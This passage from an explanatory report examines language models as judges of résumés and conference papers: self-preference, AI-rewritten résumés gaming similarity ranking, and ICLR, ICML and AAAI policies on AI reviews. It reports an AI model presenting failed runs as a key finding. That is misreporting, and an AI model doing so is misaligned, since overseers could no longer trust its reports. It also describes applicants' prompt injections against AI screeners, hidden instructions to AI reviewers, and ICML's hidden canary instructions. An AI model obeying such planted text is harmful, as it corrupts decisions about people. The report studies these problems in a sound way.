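The headline range covers the top six rows. Xu and colleagues reported 68% to 92% in an earlier, shorter conference version, published in October 2025. The gap is smaller for revised summaries, especially with GPT-4o and Qwen, probably because some of the original preference was for the extra facts in the new summaries. Even when the facts were supposed to stay the same, the six stronger judges chose their own wording in roughly 73% to 85% of pairs.

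The adjustment for quality is limited because word counts and measures of tone describe style but don't measure how convincing a summary is. The models' choices were also very one-sided. Before the adjustment, the largest gap was 98 points, which means the judge chose the applicant's summary in only about 22 of 2,245 pairs. With so few exceptions, a regression can hardly separate a preference for the author from a preference for features that nearly always appear in that author's summaries.

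In the other check, eighteen paid crowd workers compared pairs of summaries without knowing who had written them. The three models tested this way (GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA-3.3-70B) consistently chose their own summary even where the workers thought the applicant's was better, so better writing can't explain the whole preference. But the workers were not recruiters, and each comparison covered at most 90 pairs, with three workers judging 30 each. The experiment is good evidence that these models favoured AI wording more than people did, but much weaker evidence of how much more.

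### Do models favour their own text or AI text in general?

Xu and colleagues suggest that a judge favours its own text because it recognises the text as its own. They did not test this themselves but rely on earlier work by Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, who asked models to score article summaries and to identify which ones they had written. In a post about that study, *LLM evaluators recognize and favor their own generations*, they report that GPT-4 was much better at recognising its own text than two weaker models. Models that were better at this also tended to favour their own text more.

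*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out that this evidence is correlational and has other possible explanations. A model's text may actually be better, or it may be more familiar to the model. The model may also favor a certain style, and so both write in that style and reward it in others. In that case, it would rate the same style just as highly from another writer.

The comparisons between models are evidence against recognition as the main cause. GPT-4o had the largest preference against human text, so if recognition were the main reason, it should also have favoured its own summaries over those of other models. Before any adjustment, it favoured its own over LLaMA-3.3-70B's by 45 points, but it favoured DeepSeek-V3's over its own by 39.

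Averaging two judges' preferences for their own text can separate self-preference from taste that the judges share. If DeepSeek's summaries are better than GPT-4o's, DeepSeek will seem to favour itself, GPT-4o will seem to favour DeepSeek, and the average will be about zero. If both judges favour themselves, the average will be positive. The table applies this calculation to the adjusted gaps.

| Pair of judges | New summaries: each judge's preference for its own | Average | Revised summaries: each judge's preference for its own | Average |
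|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o | +12, −18 | −3 | +23, −21 | +1 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B, GPT-4o | −3, +5 | +1 | +33, −25 | +4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, LLaMA-3.3-70B | +16, +2 | +9 | +8, +6 | +7 |

All the judges, including GPT-4o, agree that GPT-4o's revised summaries are the weakest. The remaining self-preference is at most 9 points, compared with 47 to 82 points when the same three models and their larger peers judged human text. The conclusion depends partly on the adjustment for style. Without it, the averages for new summaries are 23 and 31 points in the two pairs that include LLaMA, and slightly negative in the third.

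This evidence suggests that the judges mostly favoured a style that language models share, with only a small preference for their own version of it. If so, applicants can get most of the advantage by using any strong model, without having to guess which one the employer uses. Xu and colleagues didn't test this directly, because they never asked a judge to choose between an applicant's summary and one by a model other than the judge. But GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own and its own to the applicants', so it would probably prefer DeepSeek's to the applicants' as well.

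Laurito and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI Bias*, describe the problem more broadly, as a possible bias against humans as a class. They modelled their experiment on studies of employment discrimination and had language models choose between two products, academic papers or films, one described by a person and the other by a model. The models tended to choose the option with the AI description. GPT-4 did so for 87% to 88% of products and 77% of papers, according to *AI Research Briefs*, a newsletter. Subtracting the share of choices that went to the human descriptions gives gaps of about 75 and 54 points, the measure used for the résumés. The preference therefore extends beyond hiring, and some AI reviewers also favour AI-written papers.

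### The simulated shortlists

To estimate how the bias would affect a shortlist, Xu and colleagues simulated screening in each of the 24 occupations. In each run, they entered five candidates twice, once with the candidate's own summary and once with a summary written by the judge. The judge picked four of the ten entries for interview. An unbiased judge would pick two of each kind on average. They repeated this 30 times per occupation with each of three judges.

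The researchers report that candidates who used the judge's model were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation. The advantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting, and smallest in fields such as agriculture and car repair. Taken literally, "60% more likely" means AI summaries won about 2.5 of the four shortlist places. But elsewhere the paper uses "more likely" for gaps in percentage points, and if it does so here, AI summaries won more than three.

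The number of places is fixed, so every place an AI summary gains is one a human-written summary loses. The size of the advantage also depends on how many applicants use AI, which was exactly half in the simulation. If everyone used the same model, nobody would gain from it, but an applicant who stopped would fall behind, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

A real screening system would differ from the simulation, in which the judges saw only summaries, without the work history or a job description. Real employers may also combine a model's choice with set requirements or a recruiter's opinion, which could weaken the bias. Nobody was hired, so the simulation can't show whether the employer would have ended up with worse workers. Each candidate appeared in both versions, so choosing one version over the other didn't change the ability of the people chosen.

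Fortune's *AI recruiters could be the unlikely solution to career catfishing* (2025) describes research led by the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business on AI that interviews applicants by voice. Applicants interviewed by the AI were more likely to start the job and to still be there after 30 days than those interviewed by human recruiters. The research partner, PSG Global Solutions, is a recruitment company with an interest in the result. The finding also doesn't show that AI judges résumés well, because an interview, unlike a résumé, requires applicants to answer questions on the spot.

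### An instruction and a vote

Xu and colleagues tested two remedies. One was an instruction to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote the résumé and focus on the quality of the content. The other was a majority vote among the judge and the two smallest LLaMA models, which had shown little or no self-preference. The table gives the adjusted gap in favour of the judge's own new summaries, in percentage points.

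| | GPT-4o | LLaMA-3.3-70B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 82 | 79 | 72 |
| Instruction to ignore origin | 61 | 30 | 60 |
| Vote with two small models | 30 | 23 | 29 |

The instruction is easy to add, but it helped much less with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 than with LLaMA. The researchers see its effect as evidence that the instruction disrupts self-recognition. However, telling a model to focus on content should also weaken a preference for style, so the result fits both explanations.

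The vote looks more effective, but part of its effect comes from adding noise. If the two extra voters tossed coins, they would outvote the main judge a quarter of the time. That would halve any gap, from 82 points to 41 in GPT-4o's case, but it would also halve the judge's ability to pick better candidates. The small LLaMA models may have been little better than coins, as the regression could explain almost none of the smallest one's choices. The actual vote reduced the gap by 60% to 71%, somewhat more than the 50% expected from coin tosses, but the researchers did not report whether the panel still chose the better summaries, which an employer would need to know before adopting it.

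### Whether newer models still do this

All the judges in this experiment are models from 2024 or earlier, and employers can now use much stronger ones. Self-preference was close to zero in the smallest model and largest in some of the biggest, so there is no reason to expect greater capability alone to remove it. But newer models may more reliably follow an instruction to ignore style.

The research group Epoch AI tested six late-2026 models on its own everyday tasks. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The tasks didn't include judging résumés, and the tests measured the quality of the models' work, so the result can't show whether a model would prefer its own work to a person's.

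But a model that falls short might also overrate its work because it can't see what is wrong with it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an earlier round of the same project, GPT-6 Astra planned an experiment with limits so tight that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented these failures as a key finding. A model that didn't notice such a mistake while working may well miss it again when judging the result. This kind of self-preference wouldn't require the model to recognize its own writing or favor a certain style, so telling it to ignore who wrote the text would do little to prevent it.

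### When the judge has no taste of its own

AI rewriting can also disrupt a ranking when the evaluator isn't a language model with stylistic preferences. Pappalardo (2026), in *Resume optimization with large language models disrupts candidate rankings in recruitment*, studied screening that scores résumés by their similarity to the job posting. The résumés and postings were real and predated ChatGPT. Across eight occupations, three open-weight models rewrote the résumés to fit the postings in up to ten successive steps.

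A single rewrite replaced more than half of the top five candidates in a pool of 20. It also made résumés match the posting more closely and made competing résumés more alike. In a check of every rewritten sentence against the original résumé, 37% to 74% had no support. The models therefore achieved much of the closer match by adding claims the applicant had never made.

Removing or replacing the unsupported sentences, as an employer might after checking facts, undid nearly all of the gain in match and most of the increase in similarity among applicants. But more than a third of the original top five still lost their places. Small differences in wording can decide the order when candidates' scores are close. The study shows that rewriting changes who gets through, but not that the new top five would do the job worse, because the original ranking was itself based only on similarity scores.

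This is a clearer case of gaming than the résumé summaries, because the score rose while the applicants' qualifications stayed the same. It also shows a problem with rewriting whole résumés. Xu and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving work history and education untouched so that the models couldn't invent any.

### What applicants and recruiters report

Apart from experiments, much of the evidence comes from surveys by companies that sell services to employers or job seekers. These companies have an interest in describing hiring as broken, and their surveys record what people say they do or believe.

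Greenhouse, which sells hiring software, surveyed more than 4,100 job seekers, recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, Britain, Ireland and Germany. Seventy per cent of hiring managers said they trusted AI to make faster and better hiring decisions (CPA Practice Advisor, *Survey*, 2025), but only 8% of job seekers called AI in hiring fair (Recruiting News Network, *An AI trust crisis*). Greenhouse also found applicants trying to trick AI filters with prompt injections, which are instructions placed in a document for the model that reads it. Its chief executive, Daniel Chait, calls the situation an "AI doom loop", in which job seekers use AI to apply for more jobs and recruiters look for ways to sort the larger number of applications (Paoli, *Trust is at an all-time low for both job seekers and recruiters*, 2025).

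That account is plausible, but a recruiter's sense of being overwhelmed doesn't measure how much volumes have grown. The platform records from Freelancer.com show that applications per job doubled after ChatGPT's release. For salaried jobs the evidence is less direct. *Recruitment is broken*, from SHRM, an American association of human resources professionals, says that the average cost and time of a hire have both risen over three years in which the use of generative AI grew, though other changes in the labour market could have caused that. People Matters reports that in a survey by the staffing firm Robert Half, another interested party, 84% of human resources staff reported heavier workloads and 65% of hiring managers said AI-enhanced résumés made skills harder to verify.

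Recruiters may overestimate how many applicants use AI. Survale's *AI Misconceptions and Recruiting Reality Checks* reports that in fewer than 15% of more than 300,000 responses, candidates said they had used generative AI on a résumé or cover letter. An audience of recruiting leaders had guessed 35%, 50% or 85%. Survale sells to recruiters, and candidates may not want to admit to using AI, so 15% is probably too low. But if it is roughly right, an AI judge that favours AI text puts most applicants at a disadvantage.

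*Jobseekers writing their CVs for robots rather than humans, study suggests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the British jobs site CV-Library, which also has a commercial interest, found people changing their CVs because they expected AI to read them. *Job applicants know AI is reading their CV* (Cawley, 2026) describes the same behaviour. But *Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs because they worry about sounding like AI. If a model like those Xu and colleagues tested reads their CVs first, removing the AI style could lower their chances, even if it reassures a human reader later.

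Applicants also use AI to remove information from their résumés. Sandle (2026), in *Job seekers are using AI to hide their age from recruiters*, reports survey findings that candidates cut signs of age and seniority because they fear human prejudice as much as automated screening. These edits make a résumé less informative and can hide relevant experience, but they may make hiring fairer if the employer would have used the information to discriminate.

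*A CV used to be a candidate's account of themselves* (Cawley, 2026) reports that most recruiters doubt that candidates write their own CVs. In another survey, reported in *No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, 2026), 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real people whom they had taken for AI. That figure doesn't show how many times each recruiter made the mistake. Such errors are unsurprising, since the recruiters in the Dutch study identified AI-assisted letters no better than chance.

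In a CV-Library survey of 424 recruiters and employers, 35% said AI tools were making them miss strong candidates, and 27% believed that strong applications were filtered out before interview (Salivio, 2026, *Recruiters warn AI may be screening out strong candidates*). These are guesses, because recruiters seldom learn how well a rejected applicant would have done. HRreview's *AI hiring tools ‘risk filtering out top talent’ as recruiters raise concerns* reports that more than half of the job seekers surveyed believed AI had rejected them, though job seekers know even less than recruiters about why they failed. About 40% had abandoned an application because of AI or were considering it. If the people who leave are those with other offers, employers lose some of their best applicants before any model has ranked them.

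## Machine text on both sides of conference peer review

Some machine-learning conferences publish their submissions, reviews and scores, which makes their peer review easier to study than hiring, where applicants seldom learn whether a model read their CV. Three or four volunteers, many of them authors themselves, usually review and score each paper. The authors can then reply in a rebuttal, and an area chair, usually a more senior researcher, writes a metareview recommending acceptance or rejection.

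Authors and reviewers began using AI separately, and no conference planned for models to review the work of models. Meanwhile, the number of papers grew faster than the supply of experienced reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) received 11,603 submissions for 2025 and 19,525 for 2026. According to Slashdot, reviewers for 2026 had an average of five papers each and two weeks to review them.

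### The scan of ICLR 2026

In November 2025, Graham Neubig of Carnegie Mellon University offered a reward to anyone who would check ICLR for AI text. Pangram, which sells a detector that estimates whether AI wrote a text, took up the offer and scanned all 19,490 papers and 75,800 reviews (*AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, Plagiarism Today, 2025). *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reports that the detector labelled 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in more than half. Authors seemed to rely on AI less than reviewers did. The detector classed 61% of papers as mostly human-written and 9% as more than half AI text.

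If the fully AI-generated reviews at ICLR 2026 had been spread randomly across papers, about three in five papers would have received at least one. Only about 2% of all reviews would have been fully AI-generated reviews of mostly AI-written papers, so most fully AI-generated reviews would have been of papers that people had largely written.

False alarms on ordinary human writing can't explain the 21%. Pangram also ran the detector on reviews from ICLR 2022, written before ChatGPT existed, and it labelled none of them fully AI-generated. Even an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would have produced only about 76 false labels in 2026.

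The distinction between heavily edited and fully generated reviews is much less certain. A reviewer might read a paper closely, write rough notes and have a chatbot turn them into prose. The detector analyzes only that prose, and the 2022 reviews included no such cases to test it on. The 21% is therefore good evidence that models worded a large share of the reviews, but weaker evidence that they formed the opinions. Pangram also has a commercial interest in the result, and Emi's post urges conferences to adopt detection.

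Labels on single reviews are less trustworthy than the total. Yu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?*, tested 18 detectors on 788,984 AI-written reviews paired with human ones, and concluded that AI text is difficult to identify in an individual review. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026), the writer Freddie deBoer found that Pangram labelled a 300-word passage fully AI-written, but labelled the 5,000-word essay containing it fully human. One case is little evidence about error rates, but it is relevant here because reviews are also short.

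A different method also finds more AI text in reviews than in papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) used word frequencies to estimate how much of each text came from a model. They estimated that 27% of reviews and 3% of papers at ICLR 2025 had more than 15% of their text written by a model.

### Detectors as a reason to look

Before the scan, ICLR's policies for 2026 required authors and reviewers to disclose any use of AI and take responsibility for its output. Reviewers also had to keep submissions confidential. Some authors had put hidden instructions to AI reviewers in their papers, which the organisers treat as attempted collusion.

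ICLR's organisers ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had labelled entirely AI-generated. Area chairs weighed this along with other signs of a poor review. The detectors' label alone brought no penalty, because the organisers didn't want to punish reviewers who had used AI for wording but made sound judgments. Reviewers whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for poor reviews would lose their place in the reviewer pool (ICLR, in its retrospective). This policy protects careful reviewers from a detector's mistakes but leaves area chairs to decide which reviews to believe.

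For papers, the organisers could rely on firmer evidence. Language models sometimes invent references, and anyone can check whether a cited work exists. The reference list of one paper on mapping brain activity included made-up titles and a co-author called "Jane Doe" (The Decoder's *Frustrated authors withdraw papers after realizing their reviewers are just lazy LLMs*). A reviewer noticed, and the authors withdrew the paper after their corrected version also had errors.

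ICLR searched for invented references with software that looked up each reference in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for instance when authors had translated a foreign title into English, so at least three people looked at each flagged paper before the organisers desk-rejected it (rejected it without finishing the review). ICLR desk-rejected 779 papers for violations of all kinds, and the organisers say invented references partly explain the high rate. Checking references can prove carelessness, but a paper whose references are all correct can still contain worthless research.

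Accusations against reviewers are harder to settle. The Decoder also describes authors who withdrew a paper after four reviewers recommended rejection, and who accused the reviewers of letting AI write the reviews without reading the paper. The reviews had asked for experiments that the authors said were already there, a mistake that either a model or a hurried person could make.

For 2027, ICLR has moved towards requiring records of AI use. Reviewers who use AI to write or edit a review must also submit their own unaided assessment and their exchanges with the model (ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews*). The organisers can compare the unaided assessment with the final review. The rules forbid using a model to write that assessment, but a reviewer could still do so. Authors must include a section on their use of AI (ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing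 papers*).

### Two policies at ICML

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried to let people choose whether to allow AI in reviewing. Its organisers surveyed past reviewers in November 2025. About 40% strongly preferred a ban and about 30% strongly preferred permission, while roughly half wanted a ban for their own papers (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*). These figures are rough because only 74 people answered.

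Policy A banned any use of language models in reviewing. Under Policy B, reviewers could use a model to understand the paper, find related work and polish their own text, but not to summarise the paper, list its strengths and weaknesses or draft the review (ICML). Authors could demand Policy A for their paper, but any of them who also served as reviewers then had to be willing to follow it. Each reviewer worked under one policy throughout, and the organisers did not assign Policy A to anyone who strongly preferred Policy B.

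To enforce the ban, the organisers added text to each submitted PDF, invisible to a human reader, that instructed any model to include two specific phrases in its review. They chose the phrases for each paper at random from a list of 170,000. A reviewer who pasted in a model's output would probably include both without noticing. A person was extremely unlikely to write both by chance, and someone checked every match by hand. The organisers put the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

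*On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues) reports violations in 795 ICML reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers. ICML requires each submission to name one of its authors as a "reciprocal" reviewer, and 398 of the 506 held that role for papers still under review. The organisers desk-rejected those papers, 497 in all, or about 2% of submissions. The first version of the post wrongly linked the 497 papers to all 506 reviewers rather than the 398, which Agarwal and colleagues corrected on 26 March 2026.

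These penalties rest on much stronger evidence than a judgment about style, but they also denied a paper's other authors the chance of acceptance, whatever the quality of the work. If the papers were typical and ICML accepted about the same share as ICLR 2026 (27%), more than 130 of them would otherwise have been accepted. The organisers also deleted the offending reviews, so some area chairs had to find replacements. One area chair writes in *ICML 2026 Area Chair Experience* that it was confusing not to know which policy each paper followed.

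The test caught only careless reviewers, since others could rewrite the model's text or remove the hidden instruction, whose existence was public for nearly the whole review period. In a later anonymous survey, 22.5% of respondents under Policy A admitted using a language model even though they had agreed not to, and 36.5% of those under Policy B admitted at least one forbidden use (Dudík (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*). If half of ICML's more than 17,000 reviewers worked under Policy A and 22.5% of them used a model, that would be about 1,900 people, nearly four times the number caught. The 1,486 respondents may not be typical of all reviewers, however.

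### The official AI reviews at AAAI-26

The AAAI Conference on Artificial Intelligence took the opposite approach and supplied AI reviews itself. Between August and November 2025, each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human reviews. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers. The system produced all of them in less than a day for under $1 a paper, using computing credits donated by OpenAI (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*).

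The system examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It could run code to check calculations and search the web for earlier work. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it.

Biswas and colleagues tested the system on papers into which a model had inserted 783 errors. The system caught 64% of them, compared with 43% for a model that wrote a review from a single prompt. It caught 76% of errors of correctness but only 45% of errors concerning a paper's significance. The test relied on models to insert the errors, write the reviews and judge whether each review had caught the error. Real mistakes may also be harder to find than planted ones.

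In 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated reviews on nine criteria from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six. The largest advantages were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the reader had not considered (0.61). They rated the AI reviews worse for overemphasising minor issues (by 0.38 points), making technical errors (0.22) and giving wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). The most common complaint in written comments was weak judgment of a paper's novelty and importance.

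Respondents knew which reviews came from AI and chose whether to answer. Authors sent only 575 responses about the AI reviews of nearly 23,000 papers. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, perhaps because the AI review gave no score and could not directly get their paper rejected. Only 14% of the reviewers and chairs who responded said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

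Later evidence suggests that AI reviews have improved. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, which journal editors and authors had judged unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure King and Worthington could construct. They also cite two earlier comparisons at medical journals, one favouring human reviewers and the other AI. But a review can be very useful to authors without helping a conference choose between papers. The AAAI-26 pilot did not test whether AI reviews help with that choice, because its reviews included no scores.

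### AI feedback for reviewers and authors

A conference can also use AI to improve reviews written by people. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at ICLR 2025 in which about half of nearly 45,000 reviews were randomly selected for private feedback from a system built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The system pointed out vague criticisms, questions the submission already answered and unprofessional remarks, but did not suggest new criticisms. Reviewers could ignore the feedback.

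Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% revised their reviews, compared with 9% in the control group. Two researchers who did not know which version was which preferred the revised one in 89 of 100 pairs. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these pairs from reviews that had adopted most of the suggestions, so the 89% applies to reviewers who followed the advice. Across everyone selected for feedback, reviews grew by only 14 words more than in the control group.

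The feedback had no clear effect on decisions. ICLR accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one selected review and 30.8% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. A rough calculation from the number of papers gives a 95% confidence interval for the difference of slightly below zero to about 3 percentage points, so a modest effect is still possible.

ICLR also offered authors submitting for 2027 free feedback from a Google tool, and reviewers could not see that feedback. At ICML, 31% of responding authors with experimental results said the same tool had led them to run new experiments (Andreas, Van den Broeck and colleagues (2026), in *Making Google’s Paper Assistant Tool (PAT) available to ICLR submitters*). This figure is self-reported and relayed by the organisers and Google. Still, a new experiment can improve the research itself, so writing with an AI reader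 in mind is not necessarily gaming the review process.

### Scores and acceptance

In Pangram's scan, reviews with more AI text gave higher scores, and papers with more AI text received lower ones. Emi takes the higher scores as a sign that reviewers let AI judge the paper, but people who use AI may be more lenient. The lower scores for AI-heavy papers are also weak evidence about self-preference, because they average over all reviews, including those that people wrote.

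Sharma and colleagues looked at each combination separately, using reviews from ICLR 2024 and 2025. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 10. "AI-assisted" means the researchers attributed more than 15% of the text to a model.

| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 | +0.25 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 | +0.63 |

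AI-assisted reviews seem to favour AI-assisted papers, but they may just be lenient towards weak papers, which could be more common among AI-assisted ones. Suppose AI-assisted reviews add 0.5 points to weak papers and nothing to strong ones. If 80% of AI-assisted papers and 40% of other papers are weak, the average bonus is 0.4 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.2 for the others, even though equally weak papers are treated the same.

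The data mostly fit this explanation. AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviews were more generous to weak papers in general. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra generosity towards AI-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. They conclude that there was no real favouritism, but the evidence is a little less firm than that, because few papers counted as AI-assisted and one of their regressions still found extra leniency towards AI-assisted papers of middling quality.

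Models did strongly prefer AI-written text in the résumé experiments, but there they chose between two descriptions of the same person without human input. At ICLR, a person submitted each review and could overrule the model, and the research under review varied in quality.

A model reviewing on its own did much worse. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review ICLR 2025 papers, and it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7, whatever human reviewers thought of them. GPT-4o is an old model, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that AI scores at ICLR 2026 also predicted acceptance less well than human scores did.

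Leniency in AI-assisted reviews can affect which papers are accepted. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and Davidson, 2025) estimated that AI had assisted at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) summarises the study's results: papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted than similar papers without one, and for borderline papers the difference was 4.9 points. But the researchers inferred AI use from the text of the reviews, and papers that look similar may still differ in ways that affect acceptance.

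Area chairs also use AI, which Sharma and colleagues detected in up to 49% of ICLR 2025 metareviews. At equal reviewer scores, papers with AI-assisted metareviews had about 24% higher odds of acceptance, equivalent to a 55% chance instead of 50%. Given the same reviews, GPT-4o would have accepted only 19% of a sample in which the conference accepted 47%, so the area chairs were probably not copying a model's verdict. Area chairs who use AI may be more lenient, or area chairs may use it more often when writing an acceptance.

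The strongest design comes from ICML 2026, where the organisers randomly assigned some reviewers to either a policy that banned AI or one that allowed limited help. Dudík reports near-zero effects on decisions, scores and reviewers' confidence, although reviews under the permissive policy were 5.5% to 7% longer. Allowing limited help therefore made little difference, but the result is weaker evidence about AI use itself, because many reviewers under the ban used AI anyway. If 60% of reviewers used AI under the permissive policy and 22.5% did under the ban, and AI assistance shifted a review's score by 0.25 points, the groups' average scores would differ by only 0.09.

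### Did weaker papers get in?

This evidence doesn't show that the 2026 conferences accepted worse papers. Generous reviews don't change the outcome for weak papers that still fall below the cutoff, and an area chair can discount a review that looks empty. ICLR 2026 is also a poor case for measuring how AI reviews affected decisions. During the discussion period, someone exploited a flaw in the reviewing platform and released the names of authors and reviewers. After reports of threats and collusion, the organisers restored the pre-rebuttal scores and assigned new area chairs.

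ICLR's scores have become less informative, but AI reviewing is not an obvious cause. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) uses a statistical model of first-round ratings to estimate the correlation between two reviews of the same paper. The correlation fell every year, from 0.27 in 2023 to 0.19 in 2027, while the number of reviewed papers grew from 4,833 to 40,458. In the study's simulations, the chance that ICLR would reject a paper in the top tenth rose from 13% to 25%.

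Much of that rise came in 2027, when ICLR had fewer reviews per paper and a coarser rating scale. Arbuzov and colleagues attribute most of that year's loss of accuracy to these two changes, which seem to result from congestion. Through 2025, the main change was that fewer papers received clearly high ratings. AI-assisted reviews tend to avoid harsh scores, yet the share of low ratings stayed near a third, so the spread of AI reviewing doesn't neatly explain the trend. Easier writing may have brought in more mediocre papers, but the researchers could not test that.

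Their method could also miss harm done by AI. They define a paper's quality as whatever its reviewers agree on. If several reviewers used the same model and it consistently gave higher scores for the same superficial features, their scores would agree more closely, and the method would count those features as quality. Finding out whether selection got worse would require a measure that doesn't come from the reviewers, such as whether other researchers can reproduce the results of the accepted papers.

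## Rewriting real papers to raise an AI reviewer's score

If a conference let models score papers without human reviewers, authors could have another model revise a paper until its score went up. Several research groups have tried this on papers submitted to real conferences. Models both rewrote and scored the papers, so these experiments are closed loops, although no real decision depended on them.

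In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, an ICML 2026 position paper, Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not produce paper reviews. They set two conditions for automation: it must preserve the diversity of views among reviewers, and it must not let authors easily raise scores without improving the science. They tested both conditions on ICLR 2026 papers and concluded that current systems fail them. They add that even a system that met both would not be ready until the research community had settled who is accountable for its mistakes and how much human oversight to give up.

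### Do several AI reviews add anything to one?

A second reviewer is most useful for noticing what the first one missed. Baumann and colleagues had a model turn each review into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and wording, then measured how similar the lists were (a score of 1 means that two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction). They used the labels from the ICLR 2026 scan to separate fully AI-generated reviews from the rest.

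AI-generated reviews of different papers had an average similarity of 0.486, compared with 0.467 for other reviews. The difference is small, about 0.29 standard deviations, and it falls to 0.14 among reviews of similar length. But it grows to 0.35 for the weaknesses and questions alone, so stock phrases in the summaries can't explain it.

The difference was larger when the researchers had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 randomly chosen papers. The two models' reviews of the same paper had a similarity of 0.882, compared with 0.811 for ICLR's own reviews of those papers. However, both models worked from the same detailed instructions. Claude's reviews of 22% of the papers contained the same stock question, whereas no phrase appeared in more than 1% of a sample of AI-generated reviews ICLR had received. A single official AI reviewer would probably produce more uniform reviews than thousands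 of people who each use AI in their own way.

Similar wording doesn't prove that two reviews make the same criticism, as Baumann and colleagues acknowledge. In *Twice-Told Critiques*, Gusev (2026) used a model to list the problems each review raises and match them across reviews of the same paper. The overlap between two reviews is the number of shared problems divided by the length of the shorter list. At ICLR, this overlap rose from 12.0% in 2026 to 21.3% in 2027. Reviewers raised about seven problems each in both years, but the number of new problems a third review added fell from 6.1 to 5.5.

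Two reviews that a detector flagged as AI text overlapped by 4.5 percentage points more than two unflagged reviews of the same paper. To check whether a shared AI style made criticisms easier to match, Gusev had a model reword human reviews from before ChatGPT, which raised the overlap by less than one percentage point. But the overlap between unflagged reviews also rose, from 10.8% to 14.5%, and it is unclear how much of this rise came from AI use that the detector missed. Reviews have become less diverse, though about three quarters of the points raised by a third reviewer were still new in 2027.

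More agreement is not obviously bad. An experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, suggested that about half of the accepted papers would have been different with other human reviewers. Baumann and colleagues consider the objection that AI reviewers are more consistent and less biased than people. They reply that people make different mistakes, which partly cancel when a conference combines several reviews, whereas models trained on similar data tend to make the same ones.

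Suppose each reviewer's error has a standard deviation of 1. If four reviewers' errors are independent, the error of their average has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, that standard deviation is 0.79, and adding more reviewers can't bring it below 0.71.

The reply assumes that the agreement between models is largely shared error. In the sample of 60 papers, GPT-5.1's and Claude's scores correlated at 0.49, while two human scores for the same ICLR paper correlated at only 0.18. Shared bias could explain the higher correlation between models, but so could both models measuring quality better than a hurried volunteer does. Baumann and colleagues point out that showing AI is less biased would require a true measure of paper quality, which nobody has. The lack of such a measure also makes it hard to show that AI is more biased.

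### How well AI scores predict acceptance

The researchers had no true measure of quality, so they compared scores with ICLR's final decisions. They used the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen accepted paper has a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one, counting ties as half. A useless score has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect one has an AUC of 1.

On 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score had an AUC of 0.822 and the average AI score had an AUC of 0.710. Ranking by the human scores would therefore put about 82 of 100 such pairs in the right order, and ranking by the AI scores about 71.

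Part of this gap is probably because most of these papers had more human reviews than AI ones, and an average of several scores is less noisy than a single score. On the 1,850 papers with at least two of each, the AUC was 0.798 for human reviews and 0.751 for AI reviews, a gap less than half the original size. Area chairs also saw all the scores before they decided. If they gave less weight to reviews that looked machine-written, AI scores would predict decisions less well than human scores even if both measured quality equally well.

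People may also have chosen many of the ratings attached to AI-generated reviews. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, report that AI-written reviews at ICLR 2026 had an average rating of 4.43, against 4.13 for human-written ones. When Baumann and colleagues let models choose the rating, the averages were much higher, at 7.3 for GPT-5.1 and 6.1 for Claude. GPT-5.1's ratings had a correlation of only 0.26 with human ratings, and Claude's had no clear correlation. A fully automated reviewer might therefore predict acceptance less well than the AUC of 0.710 suggests.

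### One automated rewrite

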